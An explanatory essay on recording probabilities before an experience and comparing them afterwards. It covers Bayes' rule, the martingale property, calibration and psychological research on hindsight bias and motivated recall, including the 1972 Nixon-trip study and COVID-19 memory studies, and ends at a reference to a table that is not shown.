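# Forecast revision as a test of belief: recording a probability before an experience and comparing it afterwards

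## Recording a probability and comparing it later: the basic reasoning

People can write down how probable they think a claim is before they experience, read or watch something, then compare that with what they believe afterwards. This is one way to find out whether the experience changed their mind and whether it should have. The comparison is based on Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly a person should believe a claim and how evidence should change that.

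Suppose a teacher is about to move to a school that bans mobile phones. She has a tentative opinion on whether such bans raise pupils' exam results. Informed people disagree about this, and research may not settle it for years, if ever. The evening before term starts, she writes on a card that she thinks there is a 30% chance that the bans raise results, dates the card and puts it in a drawer.

Her 30% is a credence, meaning how likely she thinks the claim is, from 0 to 100%. Her credence before her year at the school is her prior, and her credence after it is her posterior. She wrote her prior down and didn't change it, so it is a recorded prior. If someone asks her in July what she used to think and she answers without checking the card, her answer is a recalled prior, which may well differ from the recorded one.

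### Bayes' rule on the teacher's card

By July she will know whether her classes did better in their exams than her classes at the old school. Better results are more likely if phone bans work, but they could happen anyway because schools differ in many ways. Suppose she puts the probability of better results at 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 0.8/0.4 = 2.

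Bayes' rule turns these numbers into a posterior. With H for the claim, E for the evidence and the bar standing for "given", it reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator is the overall probability of better results, whether or not bans work, which is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52.

| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results better | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Results not better | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
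| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If her classes do better, she drops the "not better" row and scales up 0.24 and 0.28 until they sum to 1, keeping their ratio the same. Her posterior is then 0.24 / 0.52, or about 46%. If her classes do not do better, it is 0.06 / 0.48, or 12.5%. Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, describes this dropping and rescaling as one of the field's two core norms, along with the norm that credences should obey the laws of probability.

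The calculation is quicker in odds. A credence of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives 6 to 7, which is 46% again. For results that are no better, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, and the odds fall to 1 to 7.

This reasoning doesn't require 30% to be the right starting point, and Bayesians disagree about what would make it right. As Lin explains, subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is internally coherent, while objective Bayesians also want it to be free from bias. A colleague who starts at 60%, and who agrees with the teacher about the 0.8 and the 0.4, should move to 75% on seeing better results. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they would still be 29 points apart. The card lets the teacher examine how she revised her credence, and a person can revise well from a poor starting point.

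### The martingale property

In September the teacher cannot know which posterior she will end up with, but she can work out the average of the two, weighting each by her probability of reaching it:

0.52 × 0.4615 + 0.48 × 0.125 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

She is back at her prior, and not by luck. Multiplying each posterior by the probability of reaching it undoes the division that produced it. That leaves the two entries in the "claim true" column, which have to add up to 30%. In general form:

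P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The average of the posteriors a person expects must equal their prior. This rule is called the martingale property, after the mathematical term for a process that behaves like a fair game. People online often call it "conservation of expected evidence", after the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

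The average constrains the sizes of the possible revisions as well as their directions. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example equivalent to tossing a coin. An analyst starts with equal credence in two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that its chance of heads could be anything between 0 and 1. Five heads in a row raise the analyst's credence in the unknown-bias hypothesis from 50% to about 84%. A sixth head has a probability of about 80% and would raise that credence by roughly 6 percentage points, while a tail has a probability of about 20% and would lower it by roughly 24. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. The paper shows that this balance holds whether the analyst looks ahead by one toss or by a hundred billion.

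People can therefore sometimes foresee which way their probabilities will probably move. The analyst should bet on a small rise, but she cannot coherently expect a rise on average. In *Everything*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) makes the stronger claim that he should be unable to predict how his beliefs will change, and that ideally they would approximate a random walk. This is right if read as a statement about the average, and his argument for it is good. If he believed that in a year he would give some hypothesis a higher probability, he could raise the probability today.

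The teacher can apply that argument before she closes the drawer by asking what she would believe if the results were better, and what she would believe if they were not. If both answers are above 30%, then 30% is not her credence, and she should write a higher number or reconsider how she is reading the evidence. Yudkowsky's example of someone who fails this test comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, because witches dissemble. They also took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Someone who watched a single trial would have heard only one side of this reasoning, which might have sounded reasonable.

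There are exceptions, which matter for experiences that affect people by means other than evidence. Bostrom defers to his future self only if that self is better informed and at least as rational. Philosophers discuss this condition in connection with the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, your credence today should be *x*, given that your credence tomorrow will be *x*. In a well-known counterexample included in Lin's entry, someone eating spaghetti tonight is sure of it, and is also sure that a year from now she will have forgotten what she ate. She can foresee that her credence in "I had spaghetti that night" will drop, but it would be silly to lower it now. Spohn (2023) treats it as common knowledge that the principle holds only under restrictions.

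Forgetting is one such case, and giving in to persuasion is another. If the teacher expects to reach 60% by July because she is easily swayed and the staff room is full of enthusiasts, she has reason to distrust the July figure and none to write 60% in September. A shift she can foresee therefore points to a fault in either her current number or the way she will reach the later one, and she has to work out which.

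Even without these problems, the property is an ideal. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies it to a patient's estimated risk as test results come in. Here it means that once a doctor has taken a result into account, belief has no systematic tendency to drift further in the same direction. The paper notes that real risk estimates only approximate the exact probabilities for which the theorem holds. A probability written on a teacher's card is surely a rougher approximation than one from a fitted clinical model.

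### What to compare the recorded prior with

The most familiar use of a written forecast is to compare it with the outcome. A common measure of a single forecast's accuracy is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the claim turns out false and 0.49 if it turns out true.

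One outcome is weak evidence about whether 30% was a sensible forecast, since claims that deserve 30% come true fairly often. Judging that requires checking calibration across many forecasts. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if the events to which he assigns 30% happen about 30% of the time in the long run. The long run matters because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty independent forecasts at 30% expects six to come true but would often see four or eight.

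Calibration is also a modest standard. As Dawid points out, a forecaster who gave the long-term frequency of rain as his forecast every day would be well calibrated but useless. He cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated. Economists have a more mixed record. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, participants attach probabilities to their predictions. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), researchers who examined 16,559 forecasts from the survey found average confidence of 53% and a hit rate of 23%. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the New York Fed, compared the forecasters' stated uncertainty with the size of their errors and found the two in line at shorter horizons, but not beyond a year. The different measures probably explain some of the gap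 between these results.

Checking probabilities for consistency is no substitute for comparing them with outcomes. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, and who learns each day how the last forecast turned out, must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the end, however badly he has done so far. Dawid regarded this result as an embarrassment for the theory of coherence.

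On a contested question nobody can find that out, at least not soon. In a chapter for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), Richards Heuer set two preconditions for checking analysts' memories of their past judgments. The analysts must have given numbers ("a 75% chance" rather than "probable"), and someone must be able to determine unambiguously whether the event occurred. He found that CIA estimates seldom met both. The teacher has met the first condition but has no prospect of meeting the second. She also won't get the feedback that the National Academies, in their advice to US intelligence agencies, regard as central to good calibration.

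In July she can test one figure, the 52% chance that her own classes do better, which follows from her 0.8, 0.4 and 30%. That is a forecast about the experience, though, and no number of good exam results in one school will establish whether phone bans work in general.

She can make two other comparisons as soon as the year is over, because both need only her own answers. She can compare the recorded prior with her posterior to learn whether her belief moved and how far, and with her recalled prior to learn whether she remembers her old opinion correctly. She should write down her July credence first, then her best recollection of the September one, and only then open the drawer.

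Say her July credence is 46%. If she recalls having started at 45%, she will believe she learned nothing about phone bans that year, when in fact her credence moved 16 points. If she recalls starting at 10%, she will describe a change more than twice as large as the real one. Without the card, both accounts would sound equally sincere, and she would have no way to choose between them. Psychologists have studied this kind of error most closely where people know how things turned out. They call it hindsight bias, which *Hindsight Bias* (2012) defines as the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. On a contested question there is no outcome to distort the memory, but the person's present opinion could distort it in the same way.

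### What the check can catch

The most basic failure is that people change their minds without noticing. Heuer thought this was normal. He believed that new information changes how people see a situation so naturally and immediately that they are largely unaware of the change, and that afterwards they can hardly reconstruct what they thought before. He made an exception for judgments that were recent and precisely stated. Writing down a probability makes the judgment precise and keeps it precise after it is no longer recent.

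People can also overestimate how much they have changed their minds, or how ready they are to do so. Yudkowsky's essay *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think* takes its title from a small study by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. They asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between job offers how likely they were to pick each one. The colleagues' average confidence in their predicted choice was 66%, but 23 of the 24 chose the offer they had rated more likely, so they were much less undecided than they felt. Twenty-four job decisions are weak evidence about beliefs on public questions, but they suggest that feeling open to persuasion is a poor predictor of being persuaded.

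It is harder to tell when a revision is the wrong size, because neither a large revision nor a small one is a fault in itself. When a friend tells Bostrom that her birthday is August 11, his credence in that date should rise from about 1 in 365 to nearly 100%, and it does. Lin similarly says that the more surprising a successful prediction is, the more it should raise credence in the theory that made it, using the example of the 1919 eclipse observations, which physicists took as significant confirmation of general relativity. Small revisions can be just as proper. Someone who is already confident of a theory, and expects it to pass a test, can raise their credence only a little when it does. And if an experience was about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the correct revision is close to zero, however vivid the experience was.

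The right size of the revision depends on the likelihood ratio, and the ratio a person has in effect used can be calculated from the two credences. If the teacher goes from 30% to 60%, her odds rise from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5. She has treated the exam results as 3.5 times as probable if bans work as if they don't. If she had also recorded her likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 in September, she could see that she had then put the factor at 2. Had she stopped at 35%, the implied factor would be about 1.26, and she could ask why evidence she had expected to find fairly strong changed her credence so little.

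There may be an innocent explanation in either case. She cannot tell from the card how much effect the exam results had, as opposed to everything else she read and heard between September and July. She may also have learned that her original 0.8 was naive. But she now has a specific discrepancy to explain, which she would not have had from a general sense of having been impressed.

Some revisions are likely to be too large and others too small. People infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence, according to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021). Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise their macroeconomic expectations too much overall, which conceals both over- and underreactions to public information. An average revision of about the right size would therefore be weak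 evidence that the individual revisions were right.

The remaining fault is a change the person could have foreseen, which a single pair of numbers can rarely reveal. If the teacher's classes do better, Bayes' rule requires her to move from 30% to 46%, but someone who would have gone up whatever happened could record the same two numbers. To distinguish the two cases, she would have to write down in September what she would believe after each result, including the one she does not expect. Alternatively, statisticians can test for drift in a long series of revisions by the same person.

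### Where the advice comes from

The best-known version of the practice in business is what the management writer Peter Drucker calls feedback analysis in *Managing Oneself* (1999). He told readers to write down what they expected from every key decision and compare it with the results nine or twelve months later. He credited the idea to an obscure fourteenth-century German theologian, whom he did not name, and said that John Calvin and Ignatius of Loyola had each picked it up independently and built it into the practice of their followers. He also used it to explain the rise of the Calvinist church and the Jesuit order. He gave no source for any of these historical claims. He also gave different figures for how long he had used the method himself, 15 to 20 years in *Managing Oneself* and 50 years in a passage reproduced in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*.

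Drucker needed results to discover what he was good at. The argument for writing predictions down because memory will not preserve them came from psychology. Yudkowsky urged the practice in his essay *Hindsight bias*, relying on an argument that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff made in 1982. Fischhoff reasoned that people test their understanding of the world against past events, and that if they systematically underestimate how much those events surprised them, the tests are too easy and they find little reason to change their views.

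## Predictions about Nixon's 1972 visits: how people misremember their own probabilities

Ten years before he made that argument, Fischhoff was a graduate student in Jerusalem. He and his fellow students had read an article by the psychologist Paul Meehl about clinicians' somewhat exaggerated feeling that they had known all along how their cases would turn out. According to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016), Fischhoff immediately thought of politics, where events also look far more inevitable afterwards. In early 1972 President Nixon was about to visit China and then the Soviet Union, which gave Fischhoff a chance to test the idea.

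Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, handed out questionnaires in methodology, psychology and statistics classes at two Israeli universities. Each questionnaire listed fifteen possible outcomes of Nixon's trip to either China or the USSR, and the students gave each outcome a probability from 0 to 100%. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once, for the China trip, and the United States and the USSR agreeing to a joint space programme, for the Soviet trip.

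Fischhoff and Beyth did not tell the students that they would see the list again. Weeks or months later, the researchers asked them to fill it in with the same probabilities as before. Students who couldn't remember a probability were asked to give the one they would have given just before the trip. The outcomes were in a different order, so that students couldn't rely on remembering, for example, that their last three answers had been zero. Finally, the students marked whether they thought each event had happened. They often disagreed with one another and with the press, so the researchers scored each student's answers against what that student believed had happened.

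### What the students recalled

For each student, the researchers counted how many recalled probabilities had shifted towards what the student believed had happened and how many away. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly recalled higher probabilities than they had given. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly recalled lower ones, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

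| Trip | Predicted (1972) | Recalled (1972) | Mostly too high, events believed to have happened | Mostly too low, events believed not to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20 February | 5 March | 71% | 65% |
| USSR | 23 May | 6 June | 64% | 62% |
| China | 20 February | 11 June | 81% | 41% |
| USSR | 20 February | 11 June | 86% | 38% |
| USSR | 20 February | about 15 October | 85% | 71% |

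The delay seems to matter for events that people believed had happened. After two weeks, 67% of students erred upwards, compared with 84% after what Fischhoff and Beyth describe as three to six months, although their own dates put the longest gap at nearly eight. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the groups differed in more than the delay. The time since students made a prediction probably matters more than the time since they learned the outcome. Students asked in June about the Moscow visit had only just learned what happened there, but they had made their predictions in February, and 86% of them erred upwards.

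There was no such pattern for events that people believed had not happened. Both groups of answers collected on 11 June came from the same class, and about 60% of those students mostly recalled higher probabilities for these events than they had originally given. The researchers hadn't expected this. They suggested that people take less notice of what fails to happen, and that the trips were known for achieving less than observers had hoped, so some students may have remembered being surprised. Nixon could also have cancelled the trips, and if the students had forgotten that doubt by June, every outcome would have looked likelier in retrospect.

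Fischhoff and Beyth also looked at the sizes of the errors. They took the typical recalled probability for each original probability and fitted a line. For events believed to have happened, it was:

recalled = 54 + 0.37 × original

For events that students believed had happened, the line relating recalled to original probabilities was 54 + 0.37 × original. A student who had given a 20% chance that Nixon would meet Mao, and later knew that he had, would therefore recall a figure of about 61%. She would remember having thought the meeting more likely than not, when she had given odds of 4 to 1 against it. A student who started at 80% would recall about 84%, and the line predicts a recalled figure below the original only when the original is above 86%. For events believed not to have happened, the line was 7 + 0.63 × original, so an original 60% became about 45%.

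These lines probably exaggerate how much the outcome distorted memory. A student who gave 20% to something that most of her classmates thought likely, and then forgot her answer, might well reconstruct a higher number even if she had heard no news. Some points on the lines also come from five or fewer judgments. But forgetting alone should produce roughly as many errors downwards as upwards, and the errors were not balanced in this way for events that students believed had happened.

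### Lost surprises

The original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except for unlikely events. By the students' own judgment, 10% of the events they had given a 0% chance happened, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. These surprises almost disappeared in the recalled probabilities, where very few of the events that students remembered rating below 30% had happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth worried that misremembering probabilities in this way would interfere with learning. In their example, someone gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50%. She concludes that she more or less expected it and should have acted, so she resolves to be ready next time for anything she gives a 50% chance. But she will give the next event of the same kind a 30% chance, as she did this one, and will be unprepared again. If she had remembered the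 30%, she might have concluded that her information was poor and that she should expect more surprises.

They presented this as speculation and said they had not established a causal link. Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, notes that psychologists had long supposed that hindsight bias makes people more confident in later judgments, but knew of no empirical evidence for it.

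### Stating a prediction did not protect the memory of it

Fischhoff and Beyth asked 64 students who had attended only the second session what probabilities they would have given on the eve of the trip, and compared the answers with the median predictions that other students had made at the time. For events they believed had happened, about two thirds gave probabilities higher than the median. For the other events, slightly more than half gave lower ones. People who had stated a prediction did no better, with corresponding figures of roughly three quarters and 57%.

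The comparison is rough, because a classmate's median is a poor substitute for a person's own answer. Still, the Nixon study offers little support for the idea that the teacher would remember her number because she chose it and wrote it down. To avoid misremembering it, she has to take the card out of the drawer and reread it.

Research on preregistration, in which scientists record their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing any data, provides similar evidence. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had preregistered said they had expected their results about as much as those who hadn't (the correlation was −0.01). The study relied on presenters' own accounts of their expectations, so it can't show how many of those accounts were wrong. Blank and colleagues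 took the result as a sign that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

Feeling sure of the memory doesn't prevent hindsight bias either, and in one study the bias was larger when people felt sure. In a follow-up session described in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the true outcome of an unfamiliar scenario an average probability of 43%. The average was 11 points higher when they recognised the scenario and 25 points higher when they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly. Only 36 responses fell into that last group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

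The Nixon study has weaknesses that a modern experimenter would avoid. The participants were simply the students in three classes. Only 53% of those who made predictions were present the second time. The October answers came from some of the others, whom the researchers reached by post. Absent students may have remembered their predictions better or worse than those who attended. The instructions also allowed people to reconstruct a number they had forgotten, so the answers mix memories with guesses that can't now be separated.

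### When there is no earlier answer to remember

In other experiments, published in 1975, Fischhoff removed memory from the task. He gave people a passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal (Fischhoff, 1974, *Hindsight*). One group read it without an ending. Four other groups each read it with a different ending, presented as true: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace treaty or a stalemate without one. Everyone then judged how probable each of the four outcomes had been.

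People who had read an ending rated it as more probable than the uninformed group did. On average, reading an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it, enough to raise a 33% chance to 50%. False endings also had this effect. Fischhoff called the tendency "creeping determinism" because people came to see whatever they thought had happened as more or less inevitable, without holding any philosophical view about fate.

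He then asked new readers to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they largely failed. The passage mentions that British troops suffered from extreme heat and cold. Readers who hadn't been given an ending thought this fairly unimportant, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory thought it mattered more than anything else in the passage. Readers whom he asked to ignore the Gurkha victory still believed they would have seen that the climate mattered. In a third experiment, people also credited uninformed readers with insights that came from the ending.

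The false endings are relevant to contested questions because people's judgments shifted with what they believed, even when it was false. The shift also seems to go away when people stop believing the answer. Bernstein and colleagues cite experiments in which hindsight bias disappeared once the experimenters discredited the answer they had supplied. So if the teacher becomes convinced during the year that phone bans work, that could affect the prior she recalls, much as news from Peking affected the students' recall. Neither the Nixon study nor the Gurkha experiments tested this directly, and on a question she cares about, motive could distort her memory further.

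### Why the memory moves

Fischhoff and Beyth proposed two explanations, both involving anchoring, the habit of starting from a convenient value and adjusting it too little. A student in June may try to estimate the probability again as she would have in February, but she can't fully set aside what she has learned since. Or she may start from how likely the event seems now and lower that figure until it seems like an estimate she might have given. In both cases, the probability she remembers falls between her original estimate and her present one.

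Later researchers distinguished forgetting the original answer from reconstructing it. According to Bernstein and colleagues, most psychologists think the bias arises when people can't remember their answer and have to reconstruct it. For example, someone guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres high, learns that it is 324, and later recalls having guessed 200. Learning the correct figure also makes people somewhat less likely to remember their original guess.

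According to one account, the size of the error depends on the relative strength of two memories, one of the prediction and one of the outcome. Hearing the correct answer three times produces more bias than hearing it once, and waiting a week after hearing it produces less bias than recalling the prediction immediately. The error should therefore be largest when the prediction is old and the news is recent. In the Nixon study, that combination had the highest share of upward errors, at 86%, but the other long delays had 81% and 85%, so the differences are too small to support the account.

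Ulrich Hoffrage and colleagues offer another account, in which the bias is a by-product of learning. They propose that people update their knowledge of a subject when they learn something about it, and later rebuild their old answer from the updated knowledge because they no longer have the earlier version. Some experimental evidence supports this. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, set out to replicate a 2023 experiment in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned the true values of different objects in the same domain. Their memories of their original estimates shifted towards the truth, although nobody had told them those objects' true values, and their estimates for new objects also improved.

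People who can make sense of a surprising outcome tend to show the full bias, while people who can't may think "I never would have known that" and err in the opposite direction. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who knew how a traffic animation ended judged when an uninformed viewer would realise that a crash was coming. They thought the viewer would see a moderately surprising crash coming sooner than they had themselves, but a very surprising one later.

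### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

The students in Israel and the readers of the Gurkha passage made different kinds of error, and psychologists now treat them separately. Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs, in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three levels:

- Memory distortion is a mistake about one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen").
- Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen").
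- Foreseeability is a belief about one's own powers of prediction ("I knew it would happen").

They expect forgetting and updated knowledge to contribute mainly to memory distortion, and the search for a causal story to contribute mainly to the sense that the outcome was inevitable. They also admit that there is little evidence for separating the levels.

A recorded prior can correct only the first of these. If the teacher's card reads 30% and she recalls 50%, the card shows that she misremembered. But she could accept that she wrote 30% and still feel that the exam results were bound to improve and that any sensible person would have known. Roese and Vohs say that knowledge gained in hindsight is useful when people apply it to present and future decisions, but that they err when they use it to judge what someone should have known at the time.

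### How large the effect is, and whether it replicates

Researchers usually express the size of hindsight bias as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

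In an earlier meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a similar effect, a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies (equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35), and called it small. They estimated that at most 7 to 27% of people, depending on the task, might make a different decision because of it. But someone checking a single belief can't tell from an average whether her own error is small.

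Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the successful replication, with 890 people, and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.60. In a second study, with 608 people, they also replicated a related 1977 experiment, with a *d* of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

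One of the failed replications was a preregistered study from Brazil, also titled *Hindsight Bias*. Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.37, which looks more like a weak effect than none. The other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), also added measures of depressive symptoms and reported its main result in almost the same words, so the two studies may not be independent.

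These replications all concern judgments of how likely something was, and none repeats the Nixon study, in which people tried to reproduce their own earlier probabilities. The closest recent evidence comes from *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, in which 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task. Their memories had shifted towards how well they did (*d* = 0.36), and training meant to improve their insight into their own performance made no significant difference.

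Fischhoff concludes in his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might help.

### Whether it can be rational to revise the past

It can be correct to revise a probability after learning the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, a forecaster looking back should think that blue was somewhat more likely than 50% on that draw, because the ball is evidence about the mixture. If every mixture was equally probable to begin with, the new figure is 4/7, or about 57%. She would still be wrong to say that she had given 57% before the draw.

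The essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* goes further and defends the shift in recalled priors. Someone who said 60% and later recalls 70% may be reasoning well, provided it was never quite clear what her opinion had been. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the earlier probability is a fixed quantity, and that answering with today's estimate is about as far from rational as one can get.

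The essay is right that an outcome can be evidence about a forgotten number. Suppose a woman knows she wrote either 40% or 80% and thinks the two equally likely, so her best estimate is 60%. Then she learns that the event happened. If she is well calibrated, events she puts at 80% happen twice as often as events she puts at 40%, so she is now twice as likely to have written 80% as 40%. Her estimate should rise to about 67%.

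But guesses of this kind would be correct on average. Among events that happen, a well-calibrated forecaster in her position will have written 80% twice as often as 40%, and the average of what she wrote will also be 67%. Guessing this way would make her recalled priors consistently higher than her recorded ones only if she overrated her past forecasts. The students' recalled priors were higher for events they believed had happened. They remembered considering almost none of these events unlikely, but they had rated a fair number of them unlikely on their original questionnaires.

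## Memories of the pandemic: recall that follows present opinion

People's present opinions and wishes may distort how they recall their priors, even when there is no outcome to learn. To test this, researchers need a subject on which many people recorded their opinions early and later had reasons to remember them differently. COVID-19 was such a subject, and in Germany a survey project called COSMO had been recording people's opinions about it since 2020.

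In *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023) reported four studies of how 10,776 people in 11 countries remembered the pandemic. They concluded that many of the errors in memory came from motivated recall, in which memories are distorted in the direction a person has reason to prefer.

### Opposite errors among vaccinated and unvaccinated people

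The first study followed 1,644 German adults who had answered the survey in the summer of 2020 or the following winter. In late 2022 the researchers asked them to give their present opinions and recall their original answers. To help them remember, the researchers described the state of the pandemic at the time of the original survey and showed a chart of case numbers. The questions covered how likely people thought they were to catch the virus, how ill it would make them, how much they trusted the government and scientists, and whether the restrictions were exaggerated. People answered on scales, mostly from 1 to 7, so the recorded answers were ratings rather than probabilities.

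When people recalled how they had rated the risk of infection, their answers followed their present ratings. Each extra point in the present rating was associated with an extra 0.74 points in the recalled rating, compared with 0.16 points for each extra point in the original rating. The second figure is not significantly different from zero, but its standard error is 0.21, so the original ratings may have had some influence. Both figures come from a model in which the relationship could vary with vaccination status, so they describe the model's baseline group and not the average participant.

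Vaccinated people recalled an average rating of 4.30 for their risk of infection, but had originally given 3.68. Unvaccinated people tended to recall having been less worried than they were. The researchers also measured how strongly people identified with their vaccination status, using statements such as "I am proud (not) to be vaccinated against COVID-19". In both groups, people who identified more strongly made larger errors. With original ratings held constant, the gap between the two groups' recalled risk grew by about 0.30 points for each extra point of identification.

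This pattern is the main evidence for motive, because the errors made people's later choices look consistent with their earlier feelings. Someone who accepted the vaccine has reason to remember being worried in 2020, and someone who refused it has reason to remember being calm, especially if the choice has become part of how they see themselves. Forgetting alone would not have made the two groups err in opposite directions. Relying on a present opinion doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the analysis already allowed for each person's present rating.

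People who made larger errors also judged the government's measures more extremely, whether favourably or unfavourably, although the correlation was modest (0.24).

In the fourth study the researchers looked for similar errors in ten countries, including Japan, Mexico and the United States. They had no earlier answers from the 5,121 participants, so they asked each one to guess how compatriots had answered a survey in March and April 2020. In every country most participants overestimated how many people had expected to catch the virus. In eight of the ten, most underestimated how many had thought the illness could be serious. Guesses about other people depend on news coverage and education as well as memory, so this study is much weaker evidence about how people recall their own opinions.

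### Warnings, prizes and a question about the time of day

If people misremember because they want to, an incentive to be accurate should improve their recall. In January 2023 the researchers asked 3,105 people in Germany and Austria to recall opinions they had recorded in December 2021. One group could earn extra entries in a draw for €100 by recalling accurately, a second read about recall errors found in another study, and a third got neither. Neither the prize nor the information detectably changed accuracy.

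This is limited evidence against warnings. The researchers asked participants to guess how many people in a group of 100 had underestimated their past ratings, and then gave them a figure that varied at random between 10% and 90%. Some participants were therefore told that hardly anyone had made this error, and none were told plainly that they were likely to misremember. The figure also concerned underestimates, whereas vaccinated people mostly overestimated how worried they had been. The results were too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, but they are consistent with Fischhoff's conclusion that warnings about hindsight bias do no discernible good.

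A larger prize did reduce the bias. In July 2023, 906 vaccinated Germans recalled their opinions from 2021, and the researchers told half of them that one of their answers, picked at random, could win them €25. A perfect match guaranteed the money, and the chance of winning fell as the error grew. Someone whose 2021 and 2023 ratings of infection risk both equalled the 2021 average would typically recall a rating 1.6 points too high without the prize and about 1.2 points too high with it. Across all six pandemic questions, the prize made the errors less one-sided and strengthened the link between recalled and original answers, but it did not eliminate the bias.

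The prize could have worked simply by making people try harder. To check, Sprengholz and colleagues asked participants what time of day they had filled in the 2021 survey, because people have little reason to prefer one answer to another. The prize made no significant difference to these answers, which the researchers took as a sign that it had reduced the influence of people's motives and not just their carelessness. In a summary for clinicians, *Learning from the past* (2023), they conclude that forgetting alone did not cause the distortion.

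The comparison between pandemic opinions and time of day is not decisive evidence of motive. The prize strengthened the link between recalled and actual opinions by 0.08, and the link between recalled and actual time of day by 0.09. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, because the second rests on a single question and is much less precise. The prize's effect on one-sidedness is more suggestive of motive, at 0.35 points for the pandemic questions and 0.12 for time of day, but those estimates are also uncertain.

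Whatever causes the bias, knowing about it is no substitute for a record. The teacher with the card in her drawer could read these studies and still misremember her September credence, and a financial reward for accuracy would probably remove only part of the error. Sprengholz and colleagues could tell how wrong their participants were only because they had the original answers.

### Changing an opinion without noticing

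People kept getting new information about their risk during the pandemic, which makes their memories harder to interpret. Other researchers have studied opinions on questions that no event was likely to settle.

In 1973 the psychologists Goethals and Reckman published an experiment on high school students' opinions about busing pupils to achieve racial integration. The students recorded their opinions and then discussed busing in small groups. Each group consisted of students who agreed with one another and one person working for the researchers, who argued strongly for the other side. The students' opinions moved towards that person's. When they tried to recall their original answers, they gave answers closer to their new opinions than to their old ones, according to Wolfe and Williams (2018) in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*.

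Jeremy Dean also reports in *Our Secret Attitude Changes* that students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their original opinions correctly, so the delay of a couple of weeks does not explain the errors. He adds that the students who had changed their minds said the discussion had not significantly affected their views and had, if anything, confirmed them.

Wolfe and Williams ran a similar test on beliefs, by which they mean judgments about whether a claim is true, not feelings about it. Undergraduates rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and the researchers invited back those with clear opinions on either side. About two months later, these students read an article of about 1,900 words that presented only one side of the research. They then stated their current belief and tried to recall their original answer.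 In the table, 1 is the strongest form of a student's original opinion and 5 is "unsure".

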